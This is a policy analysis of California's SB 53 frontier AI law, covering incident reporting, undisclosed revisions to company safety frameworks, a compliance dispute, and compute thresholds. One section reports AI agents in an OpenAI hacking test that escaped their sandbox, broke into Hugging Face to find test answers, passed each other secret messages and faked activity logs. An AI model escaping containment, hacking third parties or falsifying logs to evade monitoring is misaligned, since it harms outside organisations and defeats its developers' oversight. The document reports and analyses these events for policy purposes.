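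A recall requires one company to fix one product, while a safety standard has to describe a test or design that every manufacturer can follow. A handful of similar crashes might justify a recall, but to write a standard, officials would also need to know how other companies' systems handle the same situation, what a good system can achieve and how to test for it. Crash reports contain little of this information. AI incident reports are likely to contain little of it too, and California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order a developer to recall a model.

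NHTSA's later proposals do little to strengthen the link between reporting and substantive rules. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a national program for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but participation would be voluntary. That April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the department would ease crash reporting and let more vehicles qualify for exemptions from safety standards, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

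NHTSA has also planned a regulation that would make its crash reporting requirements more permanent. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reports that the agency would consider making companies disclose how many vehicles they have on the road and how far those vehicles travel. Mileage data would correct a serious weakness of crash counts, which don't account for how much each company's vehicles drive. If one company reports 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles, the second has fewer crashes but a higher crash rate, at 10 per million miles compared with 4.

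AI developers' incident reports have the same weakness. A company whose model handles a billion conversations a week will probably have more incidents than a company with a thousand users, even if its model is safer. Officials would need some measure of use to compare the two.

AI laws could copy part of NHTSA's test for which crashes companies must report. Whether a company must report a crash involving an automated driving system depends partly on whether the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company can check this in its records without deciding who or what caused the crash, so it has less room to explain an incident away. AI incidents will often be harder to define this mechanically, but a similar rule could cover events such as unauthorized access to a model's weights.

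Safety groups value the reports even without a new standard. In April 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS 2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported extending it for three years. These are good reasons to keep the program, but they don't show that it has improved a substantive rule, so on present evidence it shouldn't count as support for the argument that disclosure leads to better rules.

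### What separates the stronger cases from the weaker ones

| What companies reported | Later rule | Strength of the documented link |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases from factories, from 1987 | Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 | Strong for the decision to regulate more pollutants; weak for what plants had to do |
| The same toxic releases | Massachusetts and Oregon laws, by 1991 | Moderate: Peach credits the data, and Oregon's law applied to companies that filed reports |
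| Prices of expensive mortgages, from 2004 | Federal Reserve lending rule of 2008 | Strong for the proposed threshold and the exclusion of prime loans; weak for the final threshold |
| Crashes of vehicles with driving automation, under a 2021 order | Federal rules on automated vehicles | Not established; the stated use is responding to particular crashes |

Together with the GHGRP, these programs suggest five conditions that make reported information more likely to improve a rule:

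1. The reports contain the facts on which the decision depends.
2. Officials can compare one company's reports with another's, which usually takes a common unit and a measure of how much activity each company has.
3. Someone in particular is expected to use the reports and has the legal power to act on them.
4. The information arrives while that person or body is making a decision.
5. The reports are accurate enough for the purpose, or their errors run in a known direction.

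Legal power to regulate is not enough by itself, since the EPA had it for greenhouse gases and NHTSA has it for automated vehicles. But it does shorten the process. The Federal Reserve Board ran the mortgage reporting system and wrote the lending rule, so its staff knew what the reports contained and did not have to persuade a legislature to read them.

Timing may explain more, because the inventory came out in 1989, when Congress was about to rewrite the Clean Air Act and the old program had few defenders. Ten years earlier, the same figures might have led to a few newspaper articles and no law. This fits the European finding about the timing of evaluations.

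How much verification the data need depends on how lawmakers use them. The toxics inventory helped to pass a law although its data had received almost no verification, while the methane charge needed more accurate reports. A legislature could reasonably hold hearings based on unverified AI incident reports, but it should have much better evidence before setting a limit, and better still before concluding that a danger is small.

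The evidence here is weakest for the condition that a law name who will use the data. Congress did not pass the right-to-know act mainly to prepare for the 1990 amendments, and an advocacy group that the law never mentioned was among the most effective users of the data. Requiring an official to analyze the filings would probably help when they are confidential, because outside groups cannot analyze them, but it may matter less when the filings are public.

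### Why famous successes exaggerate the odds

A handful of programs is too few to show which of the five conditions matter most, because the programs differ in so many ways and it is easy to find a condition that fits once the outcome is known. The conditions are better treated as guesses to test on programs chosen without regard to their results.

The well-known reporting programs are also a biased sample. The toxics inventory is famous largely because a major law followed it. Few historians would study a program whose reports went unread for twenty years.

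Writing about successes more often than failures can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose governments have created 100 reporting programs and 10 of them led to better rules. If researchers write about all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, someone who reads everything they publish will find that two-thirds of the 15 programs succeeded, when the true rate is 10%.

Even the failures that get written up are unusual, since people tend to study large or controversial programs. A fair test would select reporting laws from a given period without regard to what happened next, and follow each one for 10 or 20 years. The European study of impact assessments comes closer to this because it counted both the assessments that used earlier evaluations and those that ignored them. Its figure of about 15% is a better starting point for predicting what will happen to AI disclosures than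 the history of the toxics inventory.

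## What the first year of filings showed and missed

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required companies to publish some documents and file others confidentially. Cal OES's page on the law gives no count of the incident reports or internal-use risk summaries it has received, and the office's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2027.

Outsiders therefore have to judge the first year by the published documents and by events that became public in other ways. The most important was in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers during a test at OpenAI. A state official later testified that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

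### What companies published

Most of the leading developers had safety frameworks before California required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. Incident reporting was much rarer. CalMatters (2025) wrote that only three of 13 companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents. A mandate could therefore provide more new information about incidents than about frameworks.

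Companies still wrote new documents as the law took effect. Anthropic announced its framework on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* and kept its older voluntary policy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, including a new xAI framework from 30 December 2025 and revisions by Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind between February and April 2026.

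SB 53 was not the only reason companies published fuller frameworks, because the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a similar document. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the fuller frameworks from five companies to both US and EU deadlines. It also criticizes these frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

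The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill anticipated part of this problem, noting that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

Some thresholds have also become vaguer. In its December 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026, xAI replaced that number with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk. Google DeepMind had made a similar change in September 2025, before SB 53 became law. One of its danger thresholds had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Legislators who want to put a number in a statute now have fewer company numbers to start from.

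Microsoft had voluntarily promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Its February 2026 version relaxes this to at least every twelve months, and Microsoft explained in its list of changes that the new timing aligns with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European code both require a yearly review. This is only one commitment at one company, but a company that used to do more than the law requires can evidently drop to the legal minimum.

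The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and his coauthors, treats how detailed frameworks should be as something California still has to decide while it carries out the law.

### Changes that companies did not explain

A company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. To find out how much readers learn from such explanations, Zhu split the frameworks into individual commitments and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what triggers a safeguard or how firmly the company commits itself. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. For each, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

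Companies described 140 of the 392 material changes (36%) specifically enough for readers to learn what had changed. They mentioned another 134 only in general terms, for instance by saying that a type of commitment had changed, and did not mention the remaining 118.

Across all 12 pairs, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies clearly explained 30% of these changes, compared with 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. They left out 33% of the first group and 30% of the second. Companies seem to have been vaguer about changes that weakened commitments, but hardly more likely to hide them.

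SB 53 has not obviously improved how clearly companies explain their revisions. Companies failed to clearly explain 60% of changes in the three revisions before 2026 and 67% in the five after. The comparison can't show that the law made explanations worse, because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and one of the five later revisions is by Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover.

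Zhu found no explanation for any of xAI's four revisions, including the one in June 2026, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", but if the June revision was one, the law required xAI to publish a justification.

Zhu's study measures how well companies explain their revisions, which is only one part of compliance. For Anthropic, Zhu traced the voluntary policy, not the separate compliance framework. Anthropic's list of changes shows four versions of that framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its website, so readers have no way to check the changes it describes.

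Another weakness of the study is that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did much of the classification, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. Other Claude models' classifications matched Zhu's well on which changes were material, but less well on which ones companies had clearly explained. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that many changes go unexplained.

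The law is part of the problem, because it lets a company justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many revisions to its voluntary policy. In the revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two of them unclear. Marked-up copies would cost companies almost nothing and would let a committee's staff find the changes in minutes.

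### Is anyone complying?

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards against a high-risk model that might deceive people or hide what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release, and accused the company of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

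OpenAI denied any violation. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

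The law gave the watchdog published documents, without which nobody outside OpenAI could have made the accusation. But the documents couldn't settle the question, because the answer depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own words and on a judgment about the model that outsiders could not check. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The dispute fits a prediction that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had made three months earlier. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

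Legislators knew little more than the public. Mission Local reported that at a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She chairs the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analyzed the bill in 2025.

Her remark suggests that information about compliance may not be reaching the people who write rules. More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, the chair of a committee likely to handle any amendment could not tell whether companies were obeying it. Her remark is not evidence that any company broke the law.

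### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had confined them to an isolated computing environment and, to measure their full ability, switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents being tested ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model. Without being told to, they got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they had worked out that it might hold the answers to the test.

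*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, quotes a report that the models took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Mission Local, METR's later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its own test was the source. No one was physically injured, and the known financial damage was limited.

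### Was it a critical safety incident?

SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only if it fits one of four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena, two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, applied this rule to the intrusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

| Category | What must also be true | The Hugging Face intrusion |
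|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | The harm reaches the level in the law, such as more than $1 billion in damage | Far below that level |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | Loss of control in the ordinary sense, but no injuries |
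| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

The third row is the most surprising. OpenAI's agents left a closed environment and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. Under SB 53, this doesn't count as a reportable loss of control unless somebody gets hurt.

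Only the deception category requires no harm, but an incident must meet every element of it. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But the agents might just have been using every means available, and no public report had established whether they tried to conceal their actions.

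More evidence came in late August. According to Mission Local's summary of the investigation, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to keep OpenAI from noticing, this would be a clear case of deceiving a developer to evade its monitoring.

The intrusion began during a test, but the law excludes only behavior that the test was designed to produce. OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a controlled setting, not whether the agents would deceive it, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena so considered this element arguably met. Some news coverage described the exclusion too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

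Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the harm it could do, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The opposite reading is also reasonable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both. The harm fell short of the scale in the definition, but the category covers events that demonstrate a greater risk of such harm, whether or not it occurred. However, the law does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, or how large an increase is material, so a company's lawyers could defend either reading.

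The state decided that the event was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at the 10 August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The strongest evidence of deception became public about two weeks later, when the investigators published their findings.

A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary cybercrime, since a report to Cal OES about customer records stolen from an AI company would add little to what the state knows about frontier models. At Hugging Face, however, the models carried out the attack, and their developer had not intended it. It is hard to think of an event without casualties from which lawmakers could learn more about the risks SB 53 was written to address.

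The Assembly's background paper for the hearing may have added to the confusion. It describes SB 53 as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omits the deception category, the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report.

Governor Newsom's office answered criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review of definitions does not cover "critical safety incident", so the Legislature would have to change that definition on its own initiative.

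### Who told the public

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

OpenAI's announcement led to others. Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified at the August hearing that her company responded by reviewing 141,000 of its own test logs (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She said the review found three cases in which someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organizations while still treating the task as an exercise.

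Those three incidents fit SB 53's definition even less well than OpenAI's did. A model that believes it is following instructions isn't deceiving its developer, and Guru said no customer data was affected. Yet a legislature would want to know that three organizations had an AI model inside their systems without permission.

OpenAI also let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the intrusion. They published a report in late August, but OpenAI had limited what they could examine. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate:

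- how effective OpenAI's relevant safeguards were
- the extent of its security failures
- how well it investigated the incident and fixed the problems.

As a result, the public learned a good deal about what the agents did but much less about the company's actions. The investigation excluded what OpenAI noticed in May and why it carried on, which a lawmaker would need to know when deciding whether to require continuous monitoring.

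None of this information came from a mandatory filing under SB 53. The victim published some of it, and OpenAI chose to publish the rest or allow its publication. The law may have encouraged OpenAI to be open because it protected employees who reported a catastrophic risk, but that is a guess. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and a month after the intrusion it asked California to require monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Any new rule that responds to the intrusion will have to rely mostly on what companies volunteered.

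Voluntary disclosure also leaves a gap. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that decided not to mention it. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to an earlier incident that had not been public, the hijacking of a German website in May. Singer and his coauthors, who support SB 53's approach, write that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

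### Reports that come only after harm

Arnold and Llerena object that if companies must report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the state will mostly receive reports of events it already knows about. They also think the deception category reverses the order of reporting and investigation. A report is supposed to start an investigation, but a company may not know whether a model deceived it, or whether the danger has grown, until someone investigates.

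Requiring reports only after harm also biases the evidence. Suppose agents escape from test environments 50 times in a year and one escape injures someone. If developers must report only escapes that cause injury, the state learns of one. Lawmakers would then conclude that developers lost control once that year rather than 50 times.

Legislators might also draw the wrong lesson from the case they did hear about. Whether an escape injures anyone depends largely on where the agents go. The same failure might shut down equipment at a hospital or cause a few days of extra work at a software company. If only the hospital case is reported to the state, legislators may conclude that hospitals need better security, when the developer's test environment caused both incidents.

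The problem could appear in the first yearly report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in 2026, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Unless developers have filed reports that the public doesn't know about, Cal OES could truthfully tell the Legislature that there were no critical safety incidents that year. That would badly mislead anyone who read only the yearly report.

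Even a mandatory report might not have told Cal OES much. SB 53's form asks for little beyond the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what people trying to learn from the intrusion would need to know, including:

- how hard the test environment was to escape
- what instructions and incentives the models had
- how their safeguards differed from those on public models
- how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and stop it
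- whether similar incidents had occurred before.

A developer could fill in the form honestly without answering any of these questions.

The deadline further limits what the reports contain. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 21 July, its report would have been due by 5 August, weeks before the outside investigators finished. Under Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a developer who learns more after filing "may" amend the report, so Cal OES could receive an early, incomplete account and never get the full one. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a fast report would interfere with stopping an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards.

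A wider definition would bring in more trivial reports for someone to read. Arnold and Llerena accept that extra work because state reporting requirements are so light, but they would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They would also give an agency limited power to adjust what companies must report as it learns which events matter.

### Risks that nobody chose to assess

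Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law makes companies report their risk assessments but sets no minimum for them, as SB 53 does for internal use, companies have a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous.

The effect on the evidence can be large even if nobody lies. Suppose two companies have the same serious problem with a model they use internally, and each assessment independently has a 25% chance of finding it. A company that carries out eight assessments has about a 90% chance of finding the problem and having to tell the state, compared with 25% for a company that carries out one. Officials comparing the two sets of summaries would probably conclude that the more careful company was more dangerous.

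Incident reports have the same weakness, because the 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers the incident. Anthropic found its three intrusions by going back through 141,000 logs. SB 53 did not require that review, so a competitor that skipped it would have had nothing to disclose.

The paper *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. Their public frameworks must describe how they assess risks from internal use, and regulators could later compare those descriptions with what happened. The paper accepts, however, that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its reports.

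This constrains companies, since one that promises an assessment in its framework and skips it can face a penalty. But the constraint is only as strong as the promise, which the company can rewrite. Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy set specific triggers for a comprehensive assessment, such as a fourfold increase in computing power, adjusted for better methods. The new version instead calls for risk reports every three to six months. A regular schedule may well be better, but Zhu found that Anthropic did not say in its announcement that it had dropped the old trigger.

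A law requiring every large developer to assess internal use at least once a quarter, and to cover the same few questions, would help more. Companies would gain less by not looking for problems, and officials could begin to compare the answers.

### Redaction and anonymization

Lawmakers won't see some of what companies do report, because Cal OES must omit from its yearly report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. That is reasonable for details of a software flaw that criminals could still use. But most technical facts about an AI model that hacks would also fall under at least one of these exemptions, including many that a person drafting a security standard would need.

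The report must also be anonymized and aggregated. Arnold and Llerena think this helps, because a company is more willing to look for problems if it knows the public won't punish it for finding them. But with so few companies, anonymization removes information that lawmakers need to choose a remedy.

Suppose the law covers five large developers, and Cal OES reports three critical safety incidents for the year. The table shows how the incidents could be distributed. The last column assumes that each incident was equally likely to happen at any of the five firms.

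| Where the incidents happened | Possible combinations of firms | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three at one firm | 5 | 4% |
| Two at one firm, one at another | 20 | 48% |
| Three different firms | 10 | 48% |

The published total of three incidents could be divided among the firms in 35 ways, and the Legislature could not tell which one occurred. If all three incidents happened at one firm, the Attorney General should probably investigate it, and a new rule for the whole industry might be unnecessary. Incidents at three different firms would suggest a common weakness and make a general rule easier to justify.

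Adding details would make the report more useful but less anonymous. If Cal OES wrote that in July a model under internal testing had broken into a platform for sharing AI models, anyone who follows the industry would know the developer was OpenAI. Without the month, the target and the circumstances, legislators would learn only that a model had gained unauthorized access to something.

Cal OES could identify each firm by a code rather than by name, so that readers could see that Firm 1 had two incidents and Firm 2 had one. Lawmakers could then tell a problem at one company from a problem across the industry. But once a firm publicly disclosed one of its incidents, readers could match it to the firm's code and learn about its other incidents too.

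## California's yearly review of which models and developers the law covers

SB 53 requires the state to check every year whether the law covers the right models and companies, though it sets no date for revisiting its definition of a critical safety incident. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code assigns this yearly definitions review to the Department of Technology, whose first report is due on 1 January 2027. In early August 2026, the department's entry in the state's register of agency reports showed no filing date for the report.

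The review is an early chance to use SB 53's filings to improve a rule, because a specific department has to recommend changes by a fixed date. But the filings contain very little of the information the department needs.

### The three definitions and their purposes

The full section, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces, gives a separate purpose for each definition.

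| Definition | Present test | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it | Developers of frontier models who are "themselves at the frontier" |
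| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including its affiliates | "Well-resourced" frontier developers |

The enacted section requires the department to recommend each year "whether and how" to update each definition, so it could recommend leaving all three unchanged. The California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill instead describes this as guidance that the department "may" offer.

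All three purposes concern how advanced or wealthy a developer is rather than how dangerous its models are. The difference matters because the leading models keep improving. If a model released in 2026 can help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable model built by a smaller company in 2028 would be just as dangerous, even if it were far behind the frontier by then.

The Legislature found that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" and could require another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The department could warn legislators about such models, since it must assess evidence relevant to the purposes of the whole act. But it would find it harder to justify a definition of "frontier model" that deliberately covered models behind the frontier.

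### What the department must consider

The department has to take five considerations into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards, or in federal law, guidance or regulations, for managing catastrophic risk
2. input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. whether a company can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that it will count as a frontier developer or large frontier developer
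4. how complicated it is to determine whether the law covers a company or model
5. whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The department only has to take international standards and federal guidance into account.

So far the department has little to align with. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure of 10^26 operations for a reporting requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the Trump administration's approach centers on removing regulation it considers burdensome. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November 2026,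 and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would set a federal floor for AI legislation.

A federal floor normally leaves states free to require more. But if Congress passed a law with a narrower definition, the alignment clause would push the department to recommend that definition for California too, even though federal law didn't require it. The department could refuse only by arguing that the federal definition conflicted with SB 53's purposes.

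The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. This threshold may not count as an "international standard", because it is the law of one group of countries, but the department can still consider it as a relevant development.

The list omits the laws of other states, although New York and Illinois define frontier models in almost the same words as California. If the Legislature accepted a new figure and the other two states did not, companies would have to check each model against two thresholds. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will become harder as more states write their own definitions, and suggests that all states follow the same national and international standards. This is a good argument for rarely changing the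 definitions, but a yearly review makes sense only if they may need frequent changes.

### How the department collected input

The California Department of Technology took comments through an online form with a field for each of the three definitions and another for anything else. The department said on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page that it would review only comments submitted through the form before 1 June 2026. It also asked people not to submit confidential or proprietary information, because it might publish every response with the sender's name.

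This is fair to the public, but it's a poor way to learn how much computing power companies use. A developer that considers the figure a trade secret could not safely put it on the form. As Coglianese and colleagues argued about regulators in general, companies are more candid when their competitors can't see what they submit.

The deadline also came before the definitions became more important. In June, counting as a large frontier developer mainly affected what a company had to disclose. But in September, Governor Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asking officials to study putting independent evaluators inside the labs of all large frontier developers. A company that was content to publish a framework may object strongly to having evaluators on site, so its comments in May may not reflect what it thinks of the definition now.

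The department can consider what happened after June, because the cut-off applies to comments and not to the department's own duty to assess recent evidence. It would be strange to send the Legislature a report in January 2027 that didn't mention how the proposed laws might use the definitions.

### Can the department see the confidential filings?

Section 22757.14 requires the department to assess "recent evidence and developments". It does not name developers' filings as part of that evidence or give the department a right to see them. The department can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, and Cal OES may choose to forward incident reports to it. But the department has no clear way to get the internal-use risk summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read.

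The confidential filings are exempt from public-records requests, according to a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley. But that exemption doesn't by itself prevent one state agency from sharing the filings with another.

Cal OES could also tell the department what it had learned without handing over any documents, because the department must consider input from government bodies. But companies file only with Cal OES, which has no duty to pass anything on.

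The yearly digests from Cal OES and the Attorney General will come too late for the department's first review. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the duty to produce them begins on 1 January 2027, the day the department's report is due. If the timing works as it did for the European evaluations, the digests could first inform the review due in January 2028.

Even full access to the confidential filings would probably change little in this review. Incident reports don't have to include how much computing power went into training the model. Only large frontier developers have to send risk summaries, and only for their frontier models, so the summaries can't show whether the law should also cover models just below the threshold.

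Newsom's September order dealt separately with the definition of "critical safety incident". It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on including a range of loss-of-control incidents. The agency's recommendations include expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials therefore proposed changes to the incident definition before the scheduled review of the other three definitions had produced a report.

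### How 10^26 operations adds up

The amount of computation in a training run depends on four things: the number of chips, how many operations each can do per second, the share of that capacity the company actually uses, and how long the run lasts. Multiplying them gives the total:

C = N × S × U × T

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips, so assume the company gets 40% of their theoretical capacity. Together they perform

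100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

To reach 10^26 operations, they need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same cluster would take about three days to reach the European Union's figure of 10^25 and more than nine months to reach 10^27.

A developer knows all four numbers and can do this calculation before training starts, but an outsider has to estimate them. Suppose an outsider can establish only that the company used 80,000 to 120,000 chips at 30–50% of capacity for 25 to 35 days. The lowest estimates give 5.2 × 10^25 operations and the highest give 1.8 × 10^26. Each estimate looks fairly precise, but together they can't show whether the model is above the threshold.

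Many chips can also do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers. The law counts every operation equally, so an outsider who guesses the wrong precision could be off by another factor of two.

Later training complicates the count for the developer too, because it adds to the total. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then makes three updates of 1.5 × 10^25 each, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 with the third update. A company could therefore decide correctly that the law does not cover its original model, then become a frontier developer because of an update.

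### Why a fixed number goes out of date

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other major developers would soon cross it. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), says cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more and more developers under the law. It describes the yearly review as the law's answer to this "scope creep".

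The threshold can also come to cover too few models, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations as training methods improve. DeepSeek's models were below the threshold in October 2025, although tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or misuse than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both problems can occur at once. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a company could match a 2025 model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations with one that takes 0.8 × 10^26 in 2026, and not be covered. Meanwhile, a company that trails the leaders might double its largest training run each year, from 0.4 × 10^26 operations in 2025 to 1.6 × 10^26 in 2027, and become covered even if the leaders had moved much further ahead.

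The department can't solve both problems by changing the threshold. If the law is meant to follow the frontier, the threshold should rise as leading developers train larger models, but if it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. The law's stated purposes favor raising it, but the Legislature's finding about models behind the frontier is a reason to worry about what a higher threshold would miss.

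Training compute can be a misleading guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. According to Epoch, OpenAI could gain more by further training a smaller model than by building a bigger one. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was newer and more capable.

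The Institute for Law & AI lists three developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete: more efficient training, distillation, and models using more computation when they answer questions. It still favors combining compute thresholds with other measures. It argues that lawmakers should make thresholds quick and easy to update, since a law needs some threshold and every threshold will become outdated. California reviews which models and developers its law covers each year, but updates aren't quick because each change needs a new law.

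### Models built from other models

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, identified two cases in which the current definition is hard to apply. In one, a company fine-tunes a model whose weights another company released. Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation it used to train its Qwen models, so a company that builds on Qwen may not be able to work out the total computation.

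Curl warned that if the computation used to train the original model counts, the law might cover Airbnb for adapting Qwen to answer customers' questions. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer products with near-frontier abilities while avoiding the law. He suggested counting all the computation but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, though he conceded that this would be ambiguous too.

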